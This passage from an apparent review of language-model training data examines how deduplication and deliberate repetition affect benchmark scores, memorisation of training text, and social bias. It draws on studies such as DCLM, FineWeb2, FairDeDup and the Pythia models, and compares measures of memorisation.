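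The Anthropic experiment does not test the main reason for repeating text, which is that some documents are better than others. Its repeated sample came from the same corpus as the other text, so the results show the harm from repetition when the repeated text is no better than the rest.

### Sampling the DCLM corpus

Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, looked for that gain in DCLM-baseline, the 3.8-trillion-token corpus from the DataComp-LM study. The corpus's builders had deduplicated its parts separately, so many copies remained. Near-duplicates made up 33% of a small version of the corpus and 83% of a version built from 20 times as many crawl files.

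The researchers trained models with 7 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens, or 3.6% of the corpus, selected in different ways. The standard method picks documents at random. With this method, a page with 50 copies in the corpus appears 1.8 times in the sample on average and has an 84% chance of appearing at least once, compared with 3.6% for a page with one copy. Random sampling removes most of the repetition but still favours pages that had many copies.

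Duplicate-aware sampling keeps or drops each duplicate cluster as a whole, so a small sample is about as repetitive as the full corpus. Deduplicating the whole corpus first and then sampling at random gives every distinct page the same chance of being selected.

Fang and colleagues also ranked documents by quality and selected the best. They ranked each document by a quality classifier and by copy count and used the worse of the two ranks, so a document had to rank well on both to be selected. The table gives the average score on 22 standard tasks and the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, where guessing scores 25.

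| How the sample was chosen | Average of 22 tasks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-aware sampling | 34.1 | 25.1 |
| Global deduplication, then random | 41.7 | 28.5 |
| Random documents | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| One copy of each page that had at least seven | 45.8 | 40.0 |
| Best documents, four copies each | 44.6 | 38.5 |
| Best documents, one to four copies by rank | 46.0 | 44.2 |
| Best documents, one copy each | 46.1 | 46.0 |

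The duplicate-aware sample did worst by far, and its model was no better than guessing on MMLU, so training on the copies did harm. Random sampling beat global deduplication, probably because it favours much-copied pages. Keeping one copy of each page that appeared at least seven times also did well, although this rule discards more than 96% of the documents. In these runs, it helped to choose pages with many copies, but not to train on the same page several times.

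Some of these gaps are uncertain. Each score comes from one model. A model trained on another team's deduplicated version of the corpus scored 43.6 on the 22 tasks, only 0.8 below the model trained on the random sample. For models with 12.6 billion parameters trained on 252 billion tokens, the MMLU gap between the original corpus and that deduplicated version was only 1.5 points. Fang and colleagues also report a sample chosen by copy count alone, whose scores of 41.7 and 28.5 are identical to those for global deduplication. The two rows may describe one run, in which case the evidence for using copy count by itself comes only from the seven-copy rule.

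Repeating documents helped only when good ones were scarce. In a second test, the researchers chose 138 billion tokens from a repetitive pool of 280 billion. A model trained on the widest selection, which showed it each document about three times, scored 40.4 on the 22 tasks. Repeating better documents up to five times and weaker ones less often raised that score to 41.2 and the MMLU score from 28.3 to 30.4.

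To set the number of copies, the program goes through the corpus one document at a time. If a page has 20 near-copies and the target is four, each near-copy gets four draws, with a 1 in 20 chance of being selected on each draw. This gives four copies on average, usually of different versions of the page.

Near-copies of a document may be more useful than exact repeats. In an early experiment, Fang and colleagues kept only documents with at least 21 near-copies. They trained one model on up to four near-copies of each document and another on a single copy of each for four epochs. The first model scored 37.4 on MMLU and the second scored 32.4. The researchers say the difference between exact and near duplicates needs more study.

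They also repeated the whole corpus. With total training fixed at 252 billion tokens, going from one epoch to ten lowered the 12.6-billion-parameter model's average from 55.0 to 48.9. Doubling the weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero and so discourages overfitting, raised it to 52.3, which was better than one epoch on a corpus ten times larger with looser quality filters. Fang and colleagues suggest that global deduplication matters more as the number of epochs rises, but the evidence for this is weak. After ten epochs, the deduplicated corpus scored half a point higher on the 22 tasks but 1.5 points lower on MMLU.

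### FineWeb2: repetition guided by filters

The team behind *FineWeb2* built a repetition scheme that works without a quality classifier for each language, which few languages have:

1. The program deduplicates each language across all snapshots, keeps one document per duplicate cluster and records how many the cluster had.
2. Rule-based filters remove poor documents, such as pages with too many repeated lines or too few common words.
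3. For each cluster size, the program calculates the share of documents that the filters removed.
4. The cluster size with the lowest removal rate gets a weight of 10, so its documents appear ten times. Sizes with a removal rate above the overall average get a weight of 1, and the rest get weights in between.

In French, the filters removed an above-average share of both the pages with one copy and the 0.1% of pages with the most copies. The share removed followed a similar U shape in most languages the team checked, but the best cluster sizes shifted with corpus size. The scheme therefore repeats documents with a moderate number of copies most, and restores no copies from the largest clusters.

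The team trained separate models with 1.46 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens after each step. The scores in the table are averages over four kinds of task, adjusted so that random guessing scores zero. The last column gives the change due to repetition on general-knowledge tasks alone.

| Language | Before deduplication | Deduplicated | Also filtered | Also repeated | Change in general knowledge from repetition |
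|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 21.7 | 22.1 | 24.2 | 25.2 | +0.3 |
| Chinese | 20.3 | 20.9 | 22.5 | 24.3 | 0.0 |
| French | 18.3 | 18.0 | 21.9 | 23.6 | +0.5 |
| Russian | 18.6 | 20.1 | 22.3 | 23.4 | −0.8 |
| Thai | 11.1 | 11.0 | 11.9 | 13.1 | +0.5 |
| Turkish | 18.2 | 19.3 | 20.7 | 22.1 | −0.1 |

Deduplication alone raised the score by 1.5 points in Russian and 1.1 in Turkish, but had no measurable effect in French or Thai. Repetition raised it by 1.0 to 1.8 points in every language, a larger gain than deduplication gave in every language except Russian. The gain came from reading comprehension, common sense and language understanding, while scores on general knowledge changed by less than 0.1 points on average.

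Part of the variation between languages may come from corpus size. Based on the published word counts and average tokens per word, the final Thai corpus has roughly 47 billion tokens and the Russian one about 1.2 trillion. A run of 350 billion tokens would go through all the Thai text about seven times but use less than a third of the Russian. Deduplicating a small corpus thus replaces some repetition with extra epochs, much as in the Pythia models. Corpus size cannot explain all of the variation, because Turkish, with about 93 billion tokens, gained a good deal and French, with about 330 billion, did not.

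Dong, Pan and colleagues (2024) also found that the effect of deduplication varied by language in *BaichuanSEED*, a report from the Chinese company Baichuan. They removed duplicate documents across the whole corpus, then very common sentences, which cut their Common Crawl text by 88%. In models with 2 billion parameters, this lowered the prediction error on new text by 4.15% in Chinese and 0.66% in English. They do not explain the difference. They also judged that frequent text tends to harm a model, which fits the FineWeb2 results for the most-copied pages but not for those with moderate copy counts.

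### Copy counts in K2-V2 and xGen-small

The K2 Team also deduplicated globally to control repetition. In *K2-V2*, a web document appears three times in the training mix if it had 2 to 5 copies, five times if it had up to 100, eight times if it had up to 1,000, and ten times above that. The team chose these weights by judgement after small preliminary experiments. It recommends using the number of years a page has stayed online as a simple sign of quality, which is consistent with the FineWeb results.

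The FineWeb2 team criticises an earlier version of this scheme for giving the most weight to the most-copied pages, which its filters rated as poor quality. The K2 Team's inspection of its largest clusters also suggests that such pages are poor. These pages are too few to affect test scores, since by the published proportions, web documents with over 1,000 copies, including those with added questions and answers, supply less than 0.01% of the mix.

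Copy count and quality are related in this corpus. The team used a small model and a check on page format to select a higher-quality subset of its web text. Documents with more than one copy make up 79% of the subset's text in the mix, compared with 53% for the other web pages. The weights inflate both figures, but if both sets had the same weights, the weighting does not explain the gap.

Nijkamp, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *xGen-small Technical Report*, object to leaving duplicates in a corpus without saying so. Their report covers two Salesforce models with 4 and 9 billion parameters. They argue that incomplete deduplication secretly gives more weight to common documents, which can raise benchmark scores while making it hard to tell what caused the improvement. Their pipeline instead stores three numbers for every cluster:

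- how many copies it had;
- how many snapshots it appeared in, which shows how long the text stayed online;
- how many websites carried it.

A manual that one site hosted for ten years can have the same copy count as an advert that ten sites carried for a week, but the second and third numbers will differ. The pipeline also keeps several versions from each cluster, so that a document chosen for repetition need not appear as identical copies. Nijkamp and colleagues say they found frequent documents to be better in their own experiments, but they publish no scores from those experiments.

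### Rare and common facts

A model might need to see a fact repeatedly to remember it. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) compared how often facts occur in the training data of OLMo, an open language model, with how often the model recalls them. The probability of a correct answer rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the fact's frequency, within and across languages, and this pattern appeared early in training.

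If recall rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of mentions, a fact that falls from 5,000 mentions to 1,000 loses as much recall as one that falls from five to one. But deduplication is unlikely to remove the same share of mentions from common and rare facts. A common fact, such as a country's capital, appears on thousands of differently worded pages, and most of these survive. A rare fact may appear on one page that the crawler collected five times, and would then drop from five mentions to one and lose more recall than the common fact. However, the OLMo result is a correlation, and well-known facts may also be easier to infer from related text.

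There is little direct evidence on keeping copies of useful documents. In the Tencent experiment, keeping a single copy of every repeated passage lowered the score on a test of factual recall, and keeping more copies of short or rarely repeated passages avoided this drop. On the FineWeb2 general-knowledge tasks, deduplication raised scores slightly in five of the six languages and lowered the French score by 1.2 points. None of these tests groups facts by how many pages mention them. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) describes a suitable method, which tracks how recall of each fact changes with the number of times it has appeared in training, using about five billion tokens of Wikipedia. Applying this method to the same corpus with and without duplicates would show which facts a model recalls less well after deduplication.

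Rewording may matter more than the number of repeats. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on twenty invented facts, one after another. When each fact was taught by repeating one statement, the model ended up answering 2.9% of questions about the first nineteen facts correctly. With varied examples of each fact, it answered 36.8% correctly. The gap may be smaller in pretraining, which mixes all its documents together. Still, the result suggests that five exact copies of a page are much less useful than five different pages on the same subject.

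### Whether restored copies bring memorisation back

The studies of DCLM, FineWeb2, K2-V2 and xGen-small evaluate repetition by test scores, so evidence about memorisation has to come from other work. Training does not distinguish between a copy that a developer restored on purpose and one that deduplication missed, so ten restored copies should carry about the same risk of memorisation as ten accidental ones. In Wei and colleagues' Hubble models, memorisation was low at four copies and substantial at 16, at least in the larger models.

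*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) points to a similar range for email addresses. It tried to extract addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of one company's emails that is part of the Pile. It recovered 0.2% of the addresses that occurred once in the training data (3 of 1,806) and 27% of those that occurred at least 50 times (1,191 of 4,422). The rate hardly changed up to 13 occurrences and then climbed steeply. Addresses are short, so the results may differ for a passage of 50 tokens.

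Text with few copies still accounts for a good part of what models reproduce, because there is so much of it. Barmina and colleagues studied the text that Comma, an open model, copied from its training data when it wrote without a prompt. About 18% of the copied stretches began with a passage that occurs once in the training data, 24% with one that occurs two to nine times, and 40% with one that occurs at least 100 times. These are shares of the copied text, so they do not show that a passage with one copy is likely to be reproduced.

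Using several versions of a page, as xGen-small does, probably reduces the risk of memorisation only a little. In the mosaic-memory experiments, lightly edited copies added nearly as much memorisation as exact copies, while full paraphrases added far less. Paraphrasing would therefore offer more protection than keeping slightly different versions. It would not protect personal details, which the Hubble models also learned from reworded biographies.

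### An example: 1, 4 or 20 copies

If the crawler found a reference page about a rare mineral once in each of 20 snapshots, global deduplication would leave one copy, while deduplication within snapshots, as in FineWeb, would leave all 20. The K2 weights would include the page five times in the training mix. FineWeb2's weights would include it between one and ten times, depending on what share of pages with 20 copies its filters removed.

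Keeping copies of one page makes no difference to a corpus, but a rule for keeping copies applies to every similar page. The table assumes that the rule covers 1% of the distinct pages, that all pages are the same length, and that the other pages appear once. The detection scores are for the larger Hubble model trained on 500 billion tokens, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Copies | Share of training these pages take up | Detection score, books to biographies | Effect on test scores |
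|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.54 | Best on DCLM when good pages were plentiful |
| 4 | 3.9% | 0.56 to 0.65 | About equal, or slightly better when good pages were scarce |
| 20 | 16.8% | 0.73 to 0.90 (at 16 copies) | No study shows a gain from this many |

Keeping four copies of a page adds little risk and may bring a small gain, especially if they are different versions. A developer with more good text than the training run can use has no reason to keep more than one. Keeping twenty copies carries a risk with no demonstrated benefit, and doing so for many pages approaches the conditions in which Hernandez and colleagues found damage. That damage may be milder in a much larger corpus, just as memorisation grew more slowly in the larger Hubble corpus.

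The content of the page also affects the choice. If the page gave a private person's name and phone number, even four copies would be hard to justify, because repetition raised average scores by less than two points in the DCLM and FineWeb2 tests, and the harm would fall on someone who never agreed to it. FineWeb2 and K2-V2 set repeat weights by copy count, source and quality, and neither lowers a page's weight for containing personal details.

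## Bias after deduplication: the LAION-400M experiment and the evidence for text

Duplicates are rarely spread evenly across the groups of people a corpus describes, so removing them can change each group's share of the data, and a model trained on that data may then treat the groups differently. The most direct test so far, *FairDeDup* (Slyman, Lee and colleagues, 2024), studied models that match images with captions, not language models. Semantic deduplication slightly widened gender disparities in these models and had mixed effects across skin tone, race and age. There is little evidence for language models. One comparison of the Pythia pairs found no consistent effect, and no published study seems to have isolated the effect of deduplication on social bias.

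### How removing copies changes group shares

In a hypothetical corpus, 100 texts about people from group A have five copies each, and 100 texts about people from group B have one copy each. Texts about group A make up 500 of the 600 documents, or 83%, and texts about group B make up 17%. Keeping one copy of each text leaves 100 documents per group. If the texts about group B had the extra copies instead, deduplication would cut group B's share from 83% to 50%.

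In general, suppose a group has a share p of the documents, and the program keeps a fraction a of that group's documents and a fraction b of all the others. The group's new share is

p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

For group A in the example, p is 0.83, a is 0.2 and b is 1. If a and b are equal, the share stays the same, however much the program deletes.

Semantic deduplication could make the split uneven again. The embedding model might place texts about group B closer together, perhaps because it learned from few such texts or because they share an unusual vocabulary. If the program then deletes 40 of B's 100 texts and 10 of A's, A's share rises to 60%, and the corpus loses distinct texts about B. Something similar may have happened to technical writing in CuraWeb.

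Bias also depends on what the texts contain about each group. If a job advert that pairs "nurse" with "she" occurs 5,000 times, removing the copies weakens that stereotyped link in the data. Removing the copies of a widely mirrored profile of a female engineer weakens a link that runs against the stereotype. Models seem to learn such links. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, measured how much more often than chance certain words occur together in training data. Where the corpus linked a group more strongly with the stereotyped wording than with its opposite, the models tended to prefer the stereotyped sentence.

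That result is a correlation, but Biderman and colleagues provide causal evidence that word counts affect bias. They retrained Pythia models for the last 7% or 21% of training on text in which most pronouns were feminine, and this reduced bias on a targeted test. They edited the text rather than removing copies, so the experiment does not measure an effect of deduplication.

### Three versions of LAION-400M

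LAION-400M is a set of captioned images from Common Crawl, with little filtering beyond a check that each caption fits its image. Slyman and colleagues trained CLIP models on the roughly 375 million pairs that were still online when they downloaded the set. CLIP models place images and captions in a shared space, so they can recognise what a picture shows by finding the description closest to it.

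They trained one model on all the pairs, one on the half that remained after SemDeDup, and one on a half chosen by their own method, FairDeDup. Both methods look for near matches within 50,000 clusters of embeddings, but they differ in which duplicate they keep. Because that choice had hardly affected accuracy in earlier tests, Slyman and colleagues were free to use it to balance the data. FairDeDup chooses the survivors as follows:

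1. The researchers describe 110 kinds of people by combinations of age, gender, skin tone, race and ethnicity. A model converts three captions for each description into embeddings and averages them.
2. Within a cluster, the program picks an image it has not yet processed and treats all images above a similarity threshold as its duplicates.
3. It works out which of the 110 descriptions fits the images kept so far in that cluster least well.
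4. It keeps the duplicate that fits this description best, deletes the others and moves on to the next image.

The program balances each cluster separately. Otherwise it could make up for a lack of women among the doctors by keeping more women among the nurses.

The three models scored almost the same on general tests. The model trained on the full data had the right answer among its five best guesses for 89.9% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 89.7% for each model trained on a deduplicated half. Across six tests of recognition and search, neither deduplicated model lost more than 0.8 percentage points. A developer who looked only at these scores would conclude that removing half the data had done no harm.

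All three models trained for 16 epochs, so the two trained on half the data had about half as many updates. A difference between the full model and the SemDeDup model could come from less training, and the researchers did not train a model on a random half of the data to check this. The comparison between SemDeDup and FairDeDup avoids this problem because both used the same amount of data.

### Recognising people at work

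To look for bias, Slyman and colleagues used FACET, a set of photographs in which reviewers labelled each person's occupation or activity, apparent gender, skin tone and age. The researchers cut out 49,551 people and had each model choose among 52 classes, such as doctor or dancer. They then calculated the gap in recall, the share of people in a class whom the model labels correctly:

gap = recall for group 1 in the class − recall for group 2 in the class

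For example, if a model recognises 80 of 100 doctors who look masculine and 70 of 100 who look feminine, the gap is 10 percentage points. The table gives the average size of the gap across classes, ignoring its direction, and the largest gap in any class.

| Groups compared | Gap | Full data | SemDeDup | FairDeDup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine and feminine | Average | 10.4 | 11.3 | 10.9 |
| Masculine and feminine | Largest | 30.3 | 34.6 | 29.8 |
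| Lighter and darker skin | Average | 10.0 | 11.2 | 10.5 |
| Lighter and darker skin | Largest | 35.4 | 34.2 | 32.0 |
| Middle-aged and younger | Average | 6.3 | 5.9 | 7.5 |
| Middle-aged and younger | Largest | 26.8 | 23.0 | 22.5 |
| Middle-aged and older | Average | 9.8 | 9.6 | 8.7 |
| Middle-aged and older | Largest | 25.2 | 24.8 | 15.3 |

SemDeDup widened both gender gaps and the average skin-tone gap, but narrowed the largest skin-tone gap and all four age gaps. FairDeDup did better than SemDeDup on every measure except the average gap between middle-aged and younger people, where it also did worse than training on the full data.

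Most of these changes are small, and the researchers report only one model per data set. The largest gaps are especially unstable because they can come from classes with as few as 25 people in each group. In a group of 25, one more error lowers recall by four points, about as much as SemDeDup added to the largest gender gap. For older people, FairDeDup's largest gap was 9.5 points smaller than SemDeDup's, which is harder to explain by one or two photographs.

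### Searching for faces

The second test used FairFace, a collection of faces labelled by apparent race, gender and age. The researchers searched about 11,000 of the faces with 240 captions such as "A photo of a smart person" and took the 1,000 closest matches for each caption. For each group, they computed the logarithm of the ratio between its share of the matches and its share of the whole set. The next table gives the published averages as percentages. A group listed as "20% below" has a share of the matches that is a fifth smaller than its share of the whole set.

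| Attribute | Group | Full data | SemDeDup | FairDeDup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Most under-represented | 15% below | 20% below | 17% below |
| Gender | Most over-represented | 13% above | 17% above | 13% above |
| Race | Most under-represented | 42% below | 44% below | 40% below |
| Race | Most over-represented | 54% above | 49% above | 45% above |
| Age | Most under-represented | 46% below | 50% below | 48% below |
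| Age | Most over-represented | 27% above | 25% above | 34% above |

Gender bias was again worse with SemDeDup, on both rows. Slyman and colleagues conclude that deduplication consistently worsened gender bias and had mixed effects on the other biases. Their conclusion is more credible because tests on two unrelated sets of photographs agree, but both tests examined the same trained models, so a second training run could give a different result.

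FairDeDup also had an advantage in these tests. The researchers chose its 110 descriptions partly because fairness data sets label people by the same categories. The results don't show whether it would help groups that the descriptions leave out, such as disabled people.

### Who remained in the labelled photographs

The LAION images carry no labels for the people in them, so the main experiment does not show whom the methods removed. Slyman and colleagues checked this on a small scale by deduplicating the FACET photographs themselves, with ten random starts for the clustering. The table gives average shares.

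| People in the photographs | Before | After SemDeDup | After FairDeDup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not labelled masculine | 32.9% | 31.9% | 32.3% |
| Not labelled as lighter-skinned | 51.3% | 50.5% | 51.1% |
| Not labelled middle-aged | 44.7% | 43.6% | 44.1% |

By the formula for group shares, SemDeDup was 3 to 5% less likely to keep images of these groups than images of everyone else, and FairDeDup was 1 to 3% less likely. The difference between the methods was consistent across the ten starts. FairDeDup therefore reduced the loss but still left these groups below their original share.

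A loss of about one percentage point seems too small to explain much of a change in a model's behaviour, and the age results also count against that explanation. SemDeDup removed proportionally more younger and older people from this data set, yet the model trained on SemDeDup's half of LAION-400M had narrower age gaps in recognition. The two data sets may differ, and nobody counted ages in LAION-400M. But the result suggests that a group's share of the data is a poor guide to how well a model performs for that group.

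FairDeDup balances groups only within clusters, so if photographs of dancers split into one cluster of men and one of women, it cannot balance the two. The descriptions also depend on how the embedding model represents, say, an older woman. The test labels record how reviewers perceived the people pictured, not how those people describe themselves.

### The Pythia pairs and pronouns

For text, the closest equivalent is a test of the Pythia models in *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?* (Belem, Seshadri and colleagues, 2024). The test uses pairs of sentences that differ only in the pronoun, such as "We appreciate that he's here" and "We appreciate that she's here". A pair counts as neutral if the model gives neither version more than 1.65 times the probability of the other. The score is the percentage of neutral pairs, so an unbiased model would score 100.

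The researchers removed sentences with words that occur much more often near "he" or near "she" in the Pile, so that the wording would do little to favour either pronoun. Three of the five tests consist of sentences that ChatGPT wrote, with up to 5, 10 or 20 words. The other two, WinoBias and Winogender, are older tests about occupations, and only 409 and 107 of their sentence pairs remained after the filter. The table gives the deduplicated model's score minus the standard model's, so a positive number means the deduplicated model was fairer.

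| Model size | Up to 5 words | Up to 10 words | Up to 20 words | WinoBias | Winogender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | +6.7 | +7.2 | +4.5 | +7.8 | +2.8 |
| 160M | −1.4 | −2.6 | −2.0 | −1.5 | −3.7 |
| 410M | −17.1 | +0.4 | −5.8 | −2.0 | −1.9 |
| 1.4B | −5.5 | −4.8 | −6.8 | −3.7 | −18.7 |
| 2.8B | +4.6 | +1.9 | +1.1 | −1.5 | −1.9 |
| 6.9B | +6.5 | +0.3 | +7.9 | −3.9 | +9.4 |
| 12B | −11.7 | −8.7 | −2.1 | −1.5 | +1.9 |

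Belem and colleagues found no consistent trend. The deduplicated model was fairer in 14 of the 35 comparisons and less fair in 21. On average it scored 1.3 points lower, but the difference varies so much across the seven model sizes that the true average could easily be zero. Scores also jump between neighbouring sizes for no clear reason. On the shortest sentences, the standard model with 6.9 billion parameters scored 12 and the one with 12 billion scored 32, a bigger gap than deduplication produced in any comparison.

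The score does not show which pronoun a model prefers, so the researchers also subtracted the percentage of pairs on which the model clearly favoured "he" from the percentage on which it clearly favoured "she". For the 12-billion-parameter model, deduplication strengthened preferences in both directions. The lead for "she" on the shortest sentences rose from 21 to 49 percentage points, and the lead for "he" on WinoBias rose from 55 to 72. The WinoBias result does not establish that deduplication strengthened occupational stereotypes, because the filter had removed the sentences with the most gendered words and the comparison covers only one pair of models.

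A small effect would be hard to see in this comparison for two reasons. The deduplicated models trained for an extra half epoch, as in the memorisation tests. The filter also used word counts from the standard Pile. Deduplication may have changed which words occur near "he" and "she", but Belem and colleagues did not recount them.

### How much bias scores vary by chance

Gender-bias scores can vary widely even when the training data stays the same. For *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues retrained the five smallest Pythia models, two of them under 70 million parameters, nine more times each on the standard Pile. They changed only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the text. The researchers attribute the variation in scores between seeds more to unreliable tests, with too few or poorly written sentences, than to real differences in bias.

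Yahia and colleagues scored all ten versions of the 410-million-parameter model on two broader tests, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. Each test measures the percentage of sentence pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped version, so 50% means no overall preference. CrowS-Pairs scores ranged from 48.8% to 52.8%, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, and StereoSet scores from 56.6% to 59.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.8. Scores for single categories varied far more, with those for physical appearance ranging from 45.8% to 65.3%, a difference of 14 pairs out of 72.

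Two of the ten training runs account for much of the spread in CrowS-Pairs scores. Van der Wal and colleagues had already flagged these runs, seeds 3 and 4, as outliers because their training error jumped suddenly. They have the lowest scores, and without them the standard deviation falls to 0.7. A model that trained badly can therefore look less stereotyped, and so could a model made worse at language by a change to its data.

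On these figures, the difference between one standard model and one deduplicated model would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 1.7 points on CrowS-Pairs. A gap of less than three points between two such models would therefore be weak evidence that deduplication had an effect. Neither group of researchers scored deduplicated Pythia models with these seeds.

### Other corpora and languages

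Yahia and colleagues also tested 25 one-billion-parameter models from *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a project that trained the same model on 100 billion tokens from each of 25 versions of web and other text. Some of these corpora were deduplicated more strictly than others. RefinedWeb, for instance, was filtered and deduplicated more aggressively than C4. The model trained on RefinedWeb scored 58.3% on CrowS-Pairs and 61.6% on StereoSet, and the one trained on C4 scored 58.2% and 60.7%.

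These scores are almost the same, but they don't show whether deduplication had an effect, because the two corpora also differ in their quality filters and the years they cover, and one influence could cancel another. No two of the 25 corpora differ only in whether their builders removed duplicates.

The other comparisons suggest how much changing the mix of text might matter. Removing all of Reddit from the Dolma corpus changed overall bias scores by less than a point. Gender scores moved closer to 50% on both tests, while race scores moved in opposite directions on the two. Keeping only the top tenth of documents by a quality score raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points in one corpus and lowered it by 1.9 in another. Deduplication usually shifts the mix of topics less than a quality filter does, so its effect on average bias scores may well be smaller than these.

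For languages, the best evidence is the uneven gains from deduplication in *FineWeb2*. But each language had its own model and tests, so the results do not show whether deduplication would make a multilingual model serve speakers of different languages less equally. None of these studies compares dialects. Deduplication might affect some dialects more than others, since one that appears mostly in song lyrics and quoted dialogue may have many copies and little distinct text.

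### An experiment that would isolate the effect

PolyPythias provides ten runs of the 410-million-parameter model on the standard Pile, which is half of a suitable experiment. The other half requires nine more runs of the same model on the deduplicated Pile, where one run already exists.

The researchers would compare the two sets of models at step 98,000, before the deduplicated models start their second pass. By then the standard models have read a random 62% of their corpus, including duplicates, so they also serve as the random-removal control that the LAION experiment lacked. With ten runs of each, the comparison would probably detect a difference of about 1.5 points on CrowS-Pairs and one point on StereoSet, if scores vary as much at that step as at the end of training.

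Before training, the researchers should count how often each corpus mentions each group, how often group names occur near occupations and character traits, and how much text there is in each dialect. A third corpus would help to explain any difference between the models. It would have the same group shares as the deduplicated Pile, but it would be made by deleting documents at random within each group, so many copies would remain. If models trained on it behaved like those trained on the deduplicated Pile, the change in shares would be the likely cause. If they behaved like those trained on the standard Pile, repetition or the links between words would be more likely.

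Sentence-pair tests measure which wording a model prefers, not whether it works less well for some people. The researchers would therefore also need to measure a fairness gap like the one in the FACET test, such as the difference in prediction error between two dialects, or in accuracy on matched questions about men and women. They could run all these tests on models straight from pretraining, because any difference caused by deduplication would probably persist in the released model. In the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, Yahia and colleagues found that the CrowS-Pairs score stayed between 59% and 60% through every later stage of training.

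## How the choice of measure changes the result

Deduplication cut copying about tenfold in the C4 models, hardly changed it in the Pythia models, and stopped Moshi from reproducing the one segment its developers tested. The results vary partly because the corpora and cleaning methods differed, and partly because the teams counted different things. The same two models can differ tenfold by one measure and be nearly equal by another.

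### Exact and approximate copying

Most of these studies count only verbatim copying, often over 50 tokens. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) blocked verbatim copying altogether to examine how much such a count misses. Their filter checks each token before the model writes it, and if the token would complete a ten-token run from a stored list, the model has to use another. For GPT-Neo models, the list held every ten-token run that occurs at least ten times in the Pile.

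The output then contained none of the listed runs, but some of it still matched the training text except for a misspelling, a change in spacing or punctuation, or an "&" in place of "and". Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, had a similar filter that blocked suggestions overlapping with public code by about 150 characters. When the researchers gave it the start of a famous function from the video game Quake, it suggested nothing, but when they changed the variable names in the prompt to French, it wrote the function with French names.

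To count such close copies, Ippolito and colleagues used BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects how many short runs of words two texts share. They counted a continuation as memorised if it scored above 0.75 against the original. On unfiltered output, this gave up to twice as many memorised sequences as exact matching. They chose the threshold by reading examples, and warn that it probably counts some texts it shouldn't and misses others. The threshold is fairly strict about scattered errors. If a 50-token continuation has one wrong token in every ten, evenly spaced, its BLEU score over runs of one to four tokens is about 0.76. One more error could take it below the threshold, although most readers would still call it a copy.

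This experiment tested an output filter, not deduplication, but deduplication can produce a similar gap between measures. Removing exact repeats leaves altered copies in the corpus, and a model trained on them may reproduce a text with small differences. A count of exact matches would then show a larger fall in memorisation than a reader would notice.

Personal details need another measure. In their survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen (2024) distinguish entity-level memorisation, in which a model links facts that occurred together in training but words them differently. If a corpus contains "Ana Ruiz's number is 555 0142" and a model writes "I rang Ana Ruiz on 555 0142", neither an exact test nor a BLEU threshold is likely to flag it. Maricato's test on the Pythia models catches such cases because it looks for the address or number anywhere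 in the output.

### What the prompt contains

The survey also distinguishes extractable memorisation, which an attacker can extract without access to the training data, from discoverable memorisation, which appears when the prompt is the true beginning of a training text. Papers use these terms inconsistently. Nasr and colleagues used "extractable" in the survey's sense, but what Carlini and colleagues called "extractable" in their C4 retest is discoverable by the survey's definition. A claim that deduplication "reduces extraction" can therefore refer to either test, and on C4 the results of the two tests differed for the most frequent passages.

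The direction of a question can affect whether a test detects what a model has learned. Wei and colleagues inserted chat logs into the Hubble training data, each with a random username and remarks that reflected an assigned persona. When asked to match a username to one of ten personas, the models did little better than guessing. When asked to match a persona to one of ten usernames, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens chose correctly 34% of the time for chats with 64 copies, compared with 10% for guessing.

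### Prediction error and reproduction

Hubble also lets us compare measures on the same texts. One model's prediction error on inserted Wikipedia passages was measurably lower at 4 copies, but the same model began to reproduce passages word for word only at 16. The reproduction test gave the model the first 50 tokens of a passage and required the next 100 to match exactly.

Prediction error detects smaller amounts of learning than exact matching does. It is an average, so it falls as soon as a model predicts some tokens slightly better. An exact match requires every token to be right, and small chances of error compound over 100 tokens, so a model can learn a good deal about a passage before it can reproduce the passage exactly.

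Cutting a passage from four copies to one could therefore change prediction error without changing verbatim copying. Both results would be correct. Prediction error is the relevant measure for someone worried about whether an outsider can tell that a text was in the training data, while verbatim copying is more relevant to a publisher worried about reproduction. Wei and colleagues make a similar point about copyright disputes, where the choice of metric affects how a court might interpret an analysis.

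The result also depends on how the test uses the same prediction error. For little-read books with 16 copies, the AUROC for the larger model trained on 500 billion tokens was 0.73 when the test used the average error. It was 0.81 with Min-K%++, which focuses on the tokens that are least likely under the model. At 256 copies, the average error gave the higher AUROC, 1.00 compared with 0.95 for Min-K%++.

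Changing the question format can even reverse an effect. The researchers inserted some questions from WinoGrande, a test of common sense, into the training data in multiple-choice form. When they later posed the same questions as sentences with a blank to fill, accuracy fell as the number of copies rose. From this result alone, extra copies would seem to have made the model forget.

### Counterfactual memorisation

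A test that counts matches can credit a model with memorising text that it would have predicted anyway, such as a common template. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* uses a measure that subtracts this. For a document x,

mem(x) = average of M(A(S), x) over training sets S that include x − average of M(A(S), x) over training sets S that leave x out

S is a random part of the corpus, A(S) is the model trained on S, and M is the share of the tokens in document x that the model predicts correctly, given the true text before each one. If models trained on a document predict 80% of its tokens correctly and models trained without it predict 30%, the document scores 0.5.

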